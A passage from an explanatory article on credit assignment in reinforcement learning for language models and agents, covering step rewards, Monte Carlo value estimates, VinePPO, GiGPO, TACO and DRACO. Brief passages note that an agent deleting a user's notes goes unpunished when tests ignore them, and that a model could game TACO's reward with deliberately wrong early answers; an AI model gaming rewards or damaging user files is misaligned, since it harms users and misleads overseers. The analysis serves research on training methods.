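Judging individual steps gave agents a much faster start in Tetris. The agent placed less than one piece per second, so trainers could react to each placement. By the third game, their agents cleared 66 lines on average, while the other methods in the comparison cleared 5 at most. Most trainers stopped by the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. Two methods that learned from the game's own score cleared more than 300,000 lines after thousands of games.

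TAMER can divide a verdict among actions because the verdict's timing narrows the possible targets to a few. A verdict on a finished picture comes after all the steps, so its timing doesn't narrow the targets. TAMER's delay rule would credit only the last denoising steps, although the early ones usually affect the score more. If every step is equally likely to be the target, each of the n steps gets 1/n of the verdict, which is uniform credit divided by the number of steps.

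Knox and Stone also assume that trainers have already considered the long-term effects of an action, so the agent doesn't add up future reactions the way it would add up ordinary rewards. On this view, a human verdict on a step is closer to an estimate of its advantage than to a reward for its immediate result.

### Preferences as regret

A similar idea explains how people compare short stretches of behaviour, called segments. The usual assumption is that people prefer the segment with the larger sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead prefer the one with less regret, meaning that its decisions were closer to the best possible. If chance plays no part,

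regret = best total from the start − (rewards in the segment + best total from its end).

Suppose each move has a reward of −1 and the goal is five moves away, so the best total from the start is −5. Two moves towards the goal leave a best total of −3, and the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Two moves away from it leave a best total of −7, and the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Both segments have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will be indifferent between them.

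To test this, the researchers taught 50 people a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid, then collected 1,812 preferences between pairs of segments. The regret model predicted these choices better than the usual model, with a prediction error of 0.57 compared with 0.62, but much of the variation remained unexplained. Guessing would give an error of 0.69. The players knew the rules and the rewards, and the researchers excluded people who had not understood the game.

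Regret also gives a definite way to divide a verdict among steps: each step's share is the amount by which it lowered the best achievable total. A step that was the best available gets no blame, however bad the situation already was. The advantage in ordinary policy-gradient training instead depends on what the current policy will do next. In the earlier two-step example, uniform credit discouraged a correct first step because the model usually failed at the second. A person judging by regret would approve of the first step, because a competent solver could finish from there. Human step verdicts can therefore add information that no number of outcomes from the current policy can supply, but only if the judge knows what a competent solver would do.

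For complete trajectories, ranking by total reward and ranking by regret mostly agree. If two trajectories start from the same point and the only randomness is in the policy's choices, their starting values are equal and no reward remains to be gained at the end, so the one with the higher total reward also has the lower regret. A preference between two finished pictures from the same starting noise therefore fits both models equally well, and we can't tell from the preference alone how much regret belongs to each step.

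In a follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) ask what happens if people judge by regret but developers assume that those people add up rewards. The learned scores then estimate how far each step falls short of the best one. Training on exact scores would still lead to the best policy, because the best action in every situation scores 0 and every other action scores less. But errors in the estimates can do harm. For example, if they give a positive total to a sequence of actions that returns to its starting point, an agent can collect points forever by repeating it and never finish the task.

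The follow-up applies the same reasoning to chatbots. It treats each whole reply as a single step in the conversation, and a person choosing between two replies may already consider where each one leaves the conversation. This avoids adding up rewards over later replies, but it doesn't divide the credit among the tokens within a reply.

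## Can a step's credit be estimated from many outcomes?

A trainer who can restart the work at a step can estimate that step's credit from many outcomes. The share of right results among several continuations from a point estimates the value of that point, and the change in value across a step is the step's advantage. Researchers call this Monte Carlo estimation, the general name for averaging over random samples.

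Text is easy to restart, because the program only has to feed the prompt and the lines written so far back into the model. The rest of a rollout after any step is already one continuation of that step. Uniform credit is therefore the version of this method that takes the least compute, because it estimates the value after every step from the same single outcome.

### Eight continuations before and after a wrong line

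In the multiplication example, the model wrote that 18 × 5 is 80. Suppose its true chance of a right answer is 60 per cent before that line and 10 per cent after it, so the line's advantage is −0.5. A trainer who runs eight continuations from each point might count five right answers before the line and one after it, which gives 1/8 − 5/8 = −0.5. Another eight from each point would probably give different counts. If the true value is v, the standard error of a share of K continuations is

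√( v(1 − v) / K ),

or 0.17 before the line and 0.11 after it. The standard error of the difference is √(0.17² + 0.11²) = 0.20. The advantage is two and a half times that, and the counts would fail to show a drop only about 2 per cent of the time.

Most steps matter far less. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) found that most steps in solutions to MATH problems hardly change the chance of success. If a line lowers the chance from 60 to 50 per cent, the advantage is only −0.1, while the standard error of the estimate is 0.25. The estimate then has the wrong sign 25 per cent of the time and is exactly zero another 18 per cent. Reducing the error to 0.05 would take nearly 200 continuations from each point.

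In policy-gradient training, these errors average out over many rollouts, because luck in the continuations is independent of which step the policy chose. The average update is correct even with one continuation per point, although the label on a particular step can still be badly wrong.

### The label depends on the model that finishes the work

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used continuations to label reasoning steps without human annotators. They defined a step's quality as its potential to lead to the right answer. They collected about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems, and had a 7-billion-parameter model, the "completer", continue each solution eight times from each step. A step's soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. Its hard label is 1 if at least one continuation reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise.

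Hard labels tend to overrate false steps, because one successful continuation is enough for a step to count as good. After the line with 18 × 5 = 80, each continuation succeeds 10 per cent of the time. With eight continuations, the false line would therefore count as good 57 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9⁸). With four, it would do so 34 per cent of the time.

Wang and colleagues found a similar effect when they labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four continuations per step, 86 per cent of the hard labels were right. As they added continuations, the hard labels became less accurate, while the soft labels kept getting closer to the human ones. They still trained on hard labels because these were more convenient and produced reward models about as good.

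A correct step can also get a bad label. Suppose a strong completer solves a hard problem from a correct step 90 per cent of the time, and a weak one 5 per cent of the time. The step's soft label is then about 0.9 with the strong completer and 0.05 with the weak one. With the weak completer, all eight continuations fail 66 per cent of the time, which makes the hard label 0.

In tests by Wang and colleagues, larger completers gave labels closer to the human ones. The labels became much worse when the completer's training data left out the 160 test questions. Wang and colleagues concluded that a completer works better if it has seen the questions before. However, a completer that has memorised an answer may reach it even from a false step.

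Despite these errors, the labels were useful. When LLaMA2-70B wrote 256 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, a step reward model trained on them chose a right answer for 44.5 per cent of the problems. An outcome reward model managed 40.4 per cent, and taking the most common answer 39.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues also used both kinds of reward model to train smaller models with PPO:

| Training | LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | LLaMA2-7B, MATH | Mistral-7B, GSM8K | Mistral-7B, MATH |
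|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 66.6% | 19.2% | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| Outcome reward model | 70.8% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| Step reward model | 73.2% | 21.6% | 84.1% | 33.0% |

The step rewards added 2.3 or 2.4 percentage points on GSM8K and 0.8 or 1.7 on MATH.

### VinePPO

VinePPO uses the estimates directly instead of training a reward model on them. It replaces PPO's value network with estimates from nine continuations of each step, generated by the current policy, and keeps the rest of PPO. Every token in a step gets the step's estimated advantage. The policy does not train on the continuations.

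Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH. VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and the other methods they tried, with a wider lead on the harder MATH problems. PPO and VinePPO differed only in how they estimated values, so the gap in accuracy between them is due to the estimates.

They then checked both methods against values from 256 continuations per point, counting an estimate as correct if it was within 0.05. PPO's network improved to 65 per cent correct during training, while estimates from nine continuations were 70 to 90 per cent correct. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because nine continuations can't give a correct estimate when the true value is 0.5. The nearest possible success rates are 4/9 and 5/9. The correct estimates must have come mostly from points where the result was almost certain.

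Picking the best of five possible next steps from the same point is a harder test. For most of training, PPO's network picked the best step about as often as chance, whereas the continuations usually identified it. So PPO's credit for individual steps may have been little better than GRPO's, which would explain why GRPO could drop the network and still perform well.

The way Teng and colleagues turned values into advantages may explain why training on eight continuations did worse than uniform credit. They compared the values of different rollouts for the same question at the same point, as GRPO compares final scores. Early in a solution, every rollout's value is close to the model's average success rate on that question. If that rate is 0.5, estimates from eight continuations have a standard deviation of about 0.18 from chance alone, and dividing by their standard deviation turns this noise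 into full-sized advantages. VinePPO compares the values at two points in the same rollout, so it doesn't magnify small errors.

### How do these labels compare with human ones?

Wang and colleagues found that their step reward model chose better MATH solutions than one trained on the 800,000 human labels from Lightman and colleagues. They suggested this was because their dataset was four times as large and because the human labels were for solutions by GPT-4, which differ from those of the open models in the test.

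Human labels give better results when the task is to find the mistake. In *ProcessBench*, a model must locate the first wrong step or confirm that there is none, and the score balances the two. The table shows the results that *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* reports for several step reward models. The first two started from the same 7-billion-parameter model.

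| Step reward model | Source of its labels | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shep | Continuations | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | People | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Continuations and a model judge | 87.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | Outcomes | 54.7 | 17.5 | 34.5 |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | Outcomes and a stronger model | 67.0 | 30.7 | 46.6 |

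Continuation labels were nearly as good as human labels on grade-school problems, but almost useless for finding mistakes on the competition problems in Omni-MATH. One would expect this if the labels measure the chance of success. In *ProcessBench*, more than half of the Omni-MATH solutions that reach the right answer contain a wrong step, so a right answer is weak evidence that the steps are correct. Completers also fail more often on hard problems, even when they start from correct steps. A reward model trained on such labels can still be good at choosing solutions, because that only requires predicting whether the final answer is right.

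The 72-billion-parameter model in the third row comes from *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen team. The team combined continuations with the verdicts of a language model that reads the steps. According to *R-PRM* (2025), this reduces the noise. But the model is ten times the size of the two above it, so the table doesn't show how much of its lead comes from the labels.

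Better base models have also improved the results of training on labels from continuations. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on a cleaned-up version of these labels averaged 61.7, above the older model trained on human labels. But without this training, the same base model scored 63.8 when asked to judge the steps.

### Reading step rewards from a model trained on outcomes

A less compute-intensive approach is to train one model to predict outcomes and derive step rewards from its predictions. RUDDER, which Jose Arjona-Medina and colleagues published in 2019, before language models dominated the field, is an early example. A network learns to predict a trajectory's final score, and each step's reward is the change in the prediction when the network processes that step. If the prediction rises from 0.3 to 0.7 when an agent picks up a key, the reward for picking it up is 0.4, even if the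 door is hundreds of steps away. With perfect predictions, the change would be the step's advantage. The method redistributes the final score over the steps without requiring extra continuations.

PRIME (Cui et al., 2025; unrelated to the 2026 paper of the same name) computes step rewards from probabilities instead. It scores a whole solution by m = β log(π / π_ref), the quantity that D3PO uses for images. π is a separate copy of the language model, trained so that m is high for solutions with correct answers and low for the others. The probability of a solution is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so m is a sum with one term per token, and each term is that token's reward.

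A total can usually be divided in many ways, but here the probabilities have to add up to 1, which determines the shares. Suppose the reference model takes a good or a bad first step equally often, and succeeds 80 per cent of the time after the good one and 20 per cent after the bad one. Suppose outcome training makes every right solution 1.8 times as probable and every wrong one 0.2 times as probable. The trained model then takes the good first step with probability

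0.5 × (0.8 × 1.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.74.

With β = 1, the good step's reward is log(0.74 / 0.5) = +0.39 and the bad step's is log(0.26 / 0.5) = −0.65, although nobody labelled either step.

A real network has to learn these probabilities from limited data, and the rewards are much less precise. EurusPRM-Stage1, which uses this approach, averaged 34.5 in the table. The method has had mixed results as a training signal. In a comparison by Teng and colleagues, PRIME averaged 37.5 per cent with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and GRPO averaged 30.2. With Llama-3.2-3B, PRIME averaged 19.2 and GRPO 18.9. DAPO, a variant of GRPO that still gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, did better than PRIME with both models, averaging 39.5 and 22.7.

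### A judge of steps trained by uniform credit

The strongest outcome-trained judge so far is the 4-billion-parameter model from September 2026 mentioned earlier, which averaged 85.2 on *ProcessBench*. It writes a label for each step in addition to its analysis and verdict. The reward depends only on the verdict, but GRPO applies the resulting advantage to every token, including the step labels, so the judge is also trained with uniform credit. The training used only 3,200 solutions with outcome labels.

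The idea is that a judge who checks the steps properly will more often get the verdict right. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* supports this with a lower bound on the information that the analysis contains about the steps:

information about the steps ≥ uncertainty about the outcome before the analysis − uncertainty due to wrong verdicts − uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the steps are known.

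Suppose right and wrong solutions are equally common, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and the judge's verdict is wrong 10 per cent of the time, which leaves 0.47 bits of that uncertainty. If the steps fully determine the outcome, the last term is zero, so the analysis must contain at least 0.53 bits about the steps. But a judge can satisfy this bound without locating the mistake, because "there is a mistake somewhere" is already information about the steps.

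Something similar happened with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose verdicts on outcomes improved quickly during training while its score for finding the wrong step peaked early and then fell. The paper suggests that the model learned to recognise solutions that end badly without checking each step. A version first trained on DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning improved at both tasks. The paper recommends stopping training when outcome accuracy levels off and the analyses start getting shorter, which requires no step labels.

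With the written analysis, one 4-billion-parameter model gained 13.9 points at finding mistakes during the first pass through the data. When it had to output labels directly, it gained only 0.7 points and its verdicts on outcomes got worse.

### Advantages are safer rewards than values

Suppose the estimates are exact, and a trainer rewards each step with either the value after it or its advantage. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding advantages preserves the best policy, and they give an example in which rewarding values does not.

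A solver takes route B or route C and then makes a second choice. On route B the second choice earns 1 or 0, and on route C it earns 2/3 or 1/2. The best plan is therefore route B, for a score of 1. The model that supplies the continuations takes route B but always makes the worse second choice, so the value is 0 at the start, 0 after choosing B and 1/2 after choosing C. The table shows what a solver would collect on each route with the better second choice:

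| Route | Value after step 1 | Value after step 2 | Sum of values | Sum of advantages | Real score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1/2 | 2/3 | 7/6 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

A policy that maximises the sum of values takes route C and loses a third of a point. The sum counts the 1/2 twice, once after the first step and again as part of the 2/3. Each advantage subtracts the value the solver had before that step, so on average the advantages add up to the real score minus the starting value. The starting value is the same for every policy, so the policy with the highest average score also has the highest average sum of advantages.

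This holds whichever model supplies the continuations. With exact estimates, a weak model changes the reward for each step but not which policy earns the most in total. *Math-Shepherd* rewards steps with estimates of value, so Jia and colleagues' warning applies to it. Rewarding steps this way also encourages padding, because ten steps at 0.9 each earn twice as much as five.

The guarantee requires each step to get credit for later advantages as well as its own. In the example, the first step's own advantage is 1/2 for route C and 0 for route B, so a trainer using only that number would favour the wrong route. VinePPO credits each step with only its own advantage, but it keeps re-estimating the values with the current policy. Once the policy learns the better second choice on route B, that route's value rises to 1.

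### When do step rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged?

*What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) states the general condition. In every situation, any action that maximises the sum of step rewards from there on must also be among the best for the final outcome. The rewards can have any size, and the order of the inferior actions doesn't matter.

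One way to meet the condition is potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analysed in 1999. The trainer keeps the outcome score and adds Φ(after the step) − Φ(before the step) to each step's reward, where Φ is any function of the situation that is zero at the end. Over a trajectory, the added terms sum to −Φ(start), which is the same for all trajectories from that start. When Φ is the value, the resulting step rewards are the advantages.

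To test the condition, Wu and colleagues trained small models to identify a hidden target by choosing which tools to query before answering, with a penalty for each query. Models trained on the final outcome behaved much like the best possible planner. Models rewarded for the immediate progress of each query behaved like a rule that looks only one query ahead. The researchers then also credited each action with later progress, discounted by γ per step, and gradually raised γ. The models' choices began to match the planner's more than the short-sighted rule's at a γ between 0.5 and 0.7. The condition held in every test situation once γ reached a value between 0.90 and 0.95, and performance hardly changed after that.

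### What do the extra samples buy?

Sampling K continuations from each of n evenly spaced steps adds the equivalent of about K × n / 2 complete solutions per rollout, because the average continuation covers half the solution. With nine continuations from each of ten steps, that is 45 solutions. For a competition problem whose solution has 100 steps and 30,000 tokens, nine continuations per step add the equivalent of 450 solutions, or 13.5 million tokens, to assign credit within a single rollout.

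Sampling continuations saved training time overall on the shorter solutions that Kazemnejad and colleagues studied. Each VinePPO iteration took up to twice as long as PPO's for the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for the smaller one. But VinePPO needed far fewer updates, so it matched PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time for the larger model and a third of the time for the smaller one. It also avoided PPO's value network, which takes 112 gigabytes of memory for a 7-billion-parameter model. Increasing the number of continuations from one to three to nine raised accuracy and shortened total training time.

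These times compare VinePPO with PPO, which doesn't use uniform credit. VinePPO was also more accurate than GRPO after the same number of training rollouts, but that count leaves out the extra continuations VinePPO generates. A stricter test would let GRPO use the same amount of computation on more rollouts or questions.

Where a program can check each step, the extra samples may be unnecessary. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) trained models to write proofs for Lean, a program that checks every step and reports the first one that fails. Steps before the failure got a different reward from the failed step and everything after it. This did better than outcome rewards alone in most settings. With 64 attempts per problem, it raised one model's success rate on the MiniF2F problem set from 56.7 to 59.2 per cent, but the rate on a second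 set, ProofNet, stayed at about 19 per cent. Lean checks only whether a step is valid, so a valid step that doesn't help complete the proof can still get the better reward.

Teng and colleagues reduce the computation needed in ordinary reasoning by estimating the value of only one point in each solution. The model writes an opening, up to half the usual length of a solution. Given the opening and the original problem, it then writes eight solutions. Their average score becomes the reward for the opening, and the same eight solutions serve as the group for GRPO, so the method generates about as much text as GRPO does. On six mathematics tests with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the method averaged 48.7 per cent, compared with 46.6 when the opening was scored from a single outcome and 34.3 for GRPO. Averaging over eight outcomes therefore added about 2 percentage points, and most of the lead over GRPO seems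 to come from the method's other changes.

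## What happens when an agent's whole episode gets one verdict?

When an agent's whole episode gets one verdict, a useful search can get the blame for a later bad edit, and a needless command can get credit for a success it didn't contribute to. Over enough rollouts these errors still average out, as they do for written reasoning. But agents need more rollouts, and estimating the credit of their steps directly is harder because a trainer can't always return to the middle of an episode and try a different action.

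### How agents differ from written reasoning

In one software setup that Zhang cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per episode. Their environment is also partly random, so the same action can succeed in one rollout and fail in the next, for example because a request timed out or a web page changed.

Much of the environment is also hidden from the agent, which knows only the files it has listed and the database rows its queries have returned. An action that looks foolish afterwards may therefore have been the best one available. Zhang distinguishes bad decisions from cases where the agent lacked information it couldn't get, and from sensible searches for information that found nothing. If the episode fails, an outcome verdict penalises all three equally.

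The actions also differ in how much they affect the outcome. Choosing the wrong tool can ruin an episode, while a badly formatted message hardly matters. Many actions are hard to judge on their own. For example, the quality of a search query depends on what the search returns.

An agent can't take back an e-mail, and it can't always restore a deleted file. Even a reversible mistake may lead it to fail the episode. *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes GPT-4o working in a simulated house, where it had to find two remote controls and put them in an armchair. It put the first one in a cabinet for safekeeping, tried to correct this later, and failed the task.

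### A good search and a bad edit

Suppose an agent has to repair a program that calculates sales tax. In rollout 1, it searches for the tax function, finds the right file, changes the wrong line and submits. The tests fail. In rollout 2, it lists an unrelated folder, deletes the user's notes, runs the same search, fixes the faulty line and submits. The tests pass.

Suppose also that the agent makes this search in half of all rollouts. It passes 40 per cent of the time after the search and 10 per cent otherwise, or 25 per cent overall. If the trainer subtracts that average, every action gets +0.75 in a successful rollout and −0.25 in a failed one. The last column assumes that the wrong edit always fails, the right edit always passes, and the first two actions of rollout 2 have no effect on the tests.

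| Action | Credit in this rollout | Average credit over many rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout 1: search for the function | −0.25 | +0.15 |
| Rollout 1: change the wrong line | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Rollout 2: list an unrelated folder | +0.75 | 0 |
| Rollout 2: delete the user's notes | +0.75 | 0 |
| Rollout 2: search for the function | +0.75 | +0.15 |
| Rollout 2: correct the right line | +0.75 | +0.75 |

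The search gets a negative score in 60 per cent of the rollouts that contain it, but its average score is 0.4 × 0.75 − 0.6 × 0.25 = +0.15, so training makes it more common. Listing the folder averages zero, so training neither encourages nor discourages it.

Deleting the notes also receives zero credit on average, and better credit assignment would not change that. The tests don't check the notes, so deleting them doesn't affect the verdict. The verdict would have to take the notes into account to discourage the deletion.

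Useful searches are common in failed episodes. In *Self-Credit*, Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested search agents on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that require searching a fixed collection of documents. After GRPO training, a 32-billion-parameter agent had at least one key document in its search results for 42 per cent of the questions but answered only 33 per cent correctly. So on roughly a tenth of the questions, the agent failed after at least one useful search.

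Besides slowing training, noisy credit may lead agents to repeat themselves. Zhang describes an experiment called RAGEN, in which agents trained with one score per episode fell into an "echo trap", making the same tool call with the same settings over and over. The RAGEN researchers blamed the noise for hiding the difference between productive and redundant actions. Zhang treats this as evidence that such a failure is possible, not as a general law about long episodes.

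### Restoring the state and changing one action

The most direct way to measure an action's effect is to save the state just before it, let the agent act and finish the episode, then restore the saved state, substitute a different action and finish the episode again. Zhang proves that the average difference between the two results is an unbiased estimate of the action's effect, provided that both runs have the same policy for finishing the work, the same turn limit, the same way of reaching a verdict and the same sources of chance.

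How much a step contributes depends on what would replace it. In the repair example, the search raises the chance of passing by 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 compared with never searching at that point. It raises the chance by only 0.15 compared with the agent's usual mixture of actions, which includes the search half the time. This second difference is the advantage.

The saved state has to include everything that could affect the result, such as files, running processes and database contents. Feeding the earlier text back into the model restores none of these. It may not even restore the model's internal state exactly, so Zhang recommends repeating supposedly identical branches to see how much their results vary.

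### One log, two opposite effects

Without restoration, it may be impossible to tell from a log even whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang proves this with an example in which a hidden variable is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the action always matches it, and every episode succeeds.

To make this concrete, suppose an operator looks after a server with a warning light that the log doesn't record. The light is on half the time. The operator restarts the server whenever the light is on and leaves it alone otherwise, and every episode succeeds. The log therefore contains equal numbers of episodes with and without a restart, all of them successful. Two different worlds would produce that log:

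| | World 1: restart | World 1: no restart | World 2: restart | World 2: no restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light on | succeeds (in the log) | fails | succeeds (in the log) | succeeds |
| Light off | succeeds | succeeds (in the log) | fails | succeeds (in the log) |

In world 1, always restarting would succeed every time and never restarting would succeed half the time, so the effect of a restart is +1/2. In world 2, these success rates are reversed, so the effect is −1/2. The worlds differ only in outcomes that nobody observed, so no amount of this kind of data would be enough to tell them apart.

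This doesn't undermine ordinary policy-gradient training, because the policy picks its action at random, with probabilities that depend only on the text and pictures it has received. Among rollouts with the same context, the choice is therefore independent of the hidden state, as in a randomised trial. The problem arises when the log omits something that influenced the choice, or when a method compares actions from situations that only look the same.

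### GiGPO: comparing actions taken from the same state

GiGPO tries to get some of the benefit of restoring a state without having to restore one. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, noticed that agents working on the same task often pass through the same state, for example by returning to a page of search results. GiGPO can then compare the actions taken from that state.

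The trainer samples a group of rollouts and gives each its usual GRPO advantage. It then finds the states that occur more than once and collects the actions the agent took there. It scores each action by adding up the rewards that followed, with a reward k steps later multiplied by γᵏ, where γ is at most 1. The trainer subtracts the average score for that state to get the action's step advantage, then adds this to the rollout's advantage.

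In their example, an agent has to buy a particular item on a simulated shopping site. In one rollout, it opens the second item on the results page, sees that it is wrong, goes back, opens the first item and buys it. In another, it clicks "next page" from the same results and never finds the item. Suppose γ is 0.95, a purchase scores 1, and the trainer doesn't divide by the standard deviation:

| Action on the results page | Discounted reward | Step advantage | Rollout advantage | Total |
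|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the first item | 0.95 | +0.35 | +0.5 | +0.85 |
| Open the second item | 0.86 | +0.25 | +0.5 | +0.75 |
| Next page | 0 | −0.60 | −0.5 | −1.10 |

The order is right, but the wrong item still gets +0.75 because the agent recovered. Only the delay separates it from the right one.

The next table compares GRPO with GiGPO on this shopping site, WebShop, and on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The original results come from *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which reprints them, and the repeat results come from separate training runs by Fang and colleagues. All figures are percentages of tasks completed.

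| Model and task | GRPO | GiGPO | GRPO, repeat | GiGPO, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, ALFWorld | 72.8 | 86.1 | 70.3 | 85.2 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, WebShop | 56.8 | 67.4 | 52.2 | 62.3 |
| 7 billion parameters, ALFWorld | 77.6 | 90.2 | 79.8 | 89.5 |
| 7 billion parameters, WebShop | 66.1 | 75.2 | 67.2 | 74.8 |

GiGPO improves results by 8 to 15 percentage points without extra rollouts or a second network. Feng, Xue and colleagues put the added time at less than 0.002 per cent.

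However, they depend on states recurring. An action with nothing to compare it to gets only the rollout's advantage, as in GRPO. Fang and colleagues point out that loosening the criteria for matching states doesn't solve this, because the trainer then treats quite different situations as equal. Their method weights each comparison by how similar the two states are, and it reached 94.5 per cent on ALFWorld with the larger model.

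On open-ended search, where states recur less exactly, Yin and colleagues found that GiGPO beat GRPO on BrowseComp-Plus with a 32-billion-parameter model (38.2 against 33.3 per cent) but not with an 8-billion-parameter one (26.1 against 27.7). On GAIA, a set of research questions, GiGPO scored 13.3 per cent and GRPO 34.3. A lack of matching states can explain why there was no gain, but not a loss that large. Discounting may be part of the reason, since it favours short episodes. On BrowseComp-Plus, the smaller GiGPO agent stopped after 6.7 turns on average, compared with 10.8 for GRPO, and never opened a key document.

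GiGPO measures an action's causal effect only if the matched states are the same. On the shopping site, an agent that has already rejected the second item knows more than one seeing the results for the first time. The returning agent is more likely to choose the first item, and more likely to succeed whatever it chooses. Comparing the two visits therefore mixes the effect of the click with the effect of that knowledge. Zhang likewise concludes that GiGPO's gains support the method in the environments tested but don't establish how much each step contributed.

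### TACO: answering before and after a tool call

*TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes its comparison within a single rollout. It trains models that answer questions about pictures and can write code to crop or enlarge part of a picture. A crop may reveal a decisive detail, change nothing, or lead the model to abandon a correct answer.

The training program makes the model give an answer just before the code runs, and again after it has seen the new picture and reasoned about it. A checker scores each answer +1 if it is right, −1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is missing. The later score minus the earlier one is the value of the tool call. This value then determines which parts of the rollout get the final answer's GRPO advantage:

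| Answer before and after the call | Value of the call | Reasoning before the call | Code and later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | +2 | credit | credit |
| Right, then wrong | −2 | nothing | blame |
| Right both times | 0 | credit | nothing |
| Wrong both times | 0 | blame | nothing |

A needless tool call therefore gets no credit when the answer is right, and sound reasoning isn't penalized for an answer that the call made wrong. A call that fails to help with a hard question isn't penalized either, so the model keeps trying its tools. Training also uses the call's value a second time, as a separate reward with a weight of 0.15 that applies to the whole rollout unless the value is negative.

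With a 7-billion-parameter model, TACO averaged 68.1 per cent on twelve tests, 4.4 points above the best earlier agent of this kind. Differences in training data may account for some of that lead. A cleaner comparison changes TACO only by giving the final answer's advantage to every token. On five of the tests, this lowered the average from 72.0 to 70.0 per cent, so directing the credit added about 2 points. TACO also earned a higher accuracy reward during training than standard GRPO did.

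The method adds two short answers per rollout and needs no judge model. On a visual search test, the trained agent took 2.3 seconds per question, compared with 3.6 for the most accurate earlier agent.

Of these remedies, TACO comes closest to Zhang's restored-state comparison. It compares two answers that start from the same question, picture and earlier reasoning, one given after a tool call and the other given at once. But this measures the combined effect of the tool call and all the reasoning after it. Feng, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the extra reasoning, rather than the new picture, may have corrected the answer. Multiple calls also share one value, although nearly all the experiments involved a single call.

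When the researchers rewarded the sum of the two scores, the model learned to write its answer early, and its accuracy ended up below GRPO's. Rewarding the difference prevents this, because an early right answer raises both scores and so gains the model nothing. But a model could still raise the difference by giving a wrong answer before the call and a right one after it. The small weight on this reward limits the incentive to do so but doesn't remove it.

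The method also suits only some tasks. In the repair example, the program fails its tests both before and after the search for the tax function, so the search would get a value of zero, even though it quadruples the chance of success.

### DRACO: asking a judge which steps mattered

Many agent tasks have no reliable test of success. *DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to judge the finished episode and identify the steps behind each verdict.

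The judge writes criteria for the task, then adds more after reading each rollout in the group. The trainer drops any criterion that no rollout failed. The judge marks the rest as passed, failed or not applicable and cites the steps responsible. A rollout with p passes and f failures scores (p − f) / (p + f), and GRPO turns the scores into advantages as usual.

DRACO then divides each rollout's advantage A among its steps. A step's quality Q is the share of the criteria citing it that the rollout passed. Its weight w is Q if A is positive and 1 − Q if A is negative, so good steps get most of the credit and bad steps most of the blame. Each token in the step gets

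A × (tokens in all steps / tokens in this step) × (w / sum of all the weights).

Suppose the failed repair has an advantage of −0.25 and four steps of 100 tokens each:

| Step | Criteria passed and failed | Weight | Credit per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the function | 2 passed | 0 | 0 |
| Open the file | 1 passed, 1 failed | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Change the wrong line | 2 failed | 1 | −0.4 |
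| Submit without testing | 1 failed | 1 | −0.4 |

The average is still −0.25, so the rollout has the same total influence as under uniform credit. The search now escapes blame.

The researchers trained a 27-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated apps for tasks such as messaging and payments. They used AppWorld's own tests as a training signal in only one comparison. They also tested the models on harder AppWorld tasks and on a banking customer-service simulation that they did not use in training.

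| Training | AppWorld | AppWorld, harder tasks | Banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4% | 49.7% | 15.8% |
| GRPO with AppWorld's tests | 80.0% | 59.9% | 17.6% |
| Judge's criteria, uniform credit | 82.1% | 59.3% | 19.7% |
| Judge's criteria, step credit (DRACO) | 85.3% | 61.5% | 20.4% |

DRACO scored 5.3 points higher than GRPO on the standard tasks, with 2.1 points coming from the criteria and 3.2 from step credit. Step credit also added 2.2 points on the harder tasks and 0.7 in banking. With a fixed list of criteria for all tasks, step credit added 0.8 points on the standard tasks and lowered both other scores, presumably because general criteria are of little use for judging particular steps. Each setting had only one training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

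The judge, GPT-5.4, cost $1,607 for 100 training updates. Using the model in training as its own judge cut this to $316, but the score on the standard tasks fell to 81.1 per cent.

DRACO's credit is a proxy, because the judge only estimates which steps mattered and nobody replays the episode without them. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that a higher success rate doesn't show that the credit reached the right steps, since training can raise that rate even when it rewards the wrong ones.

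### Citations and predictions as credit

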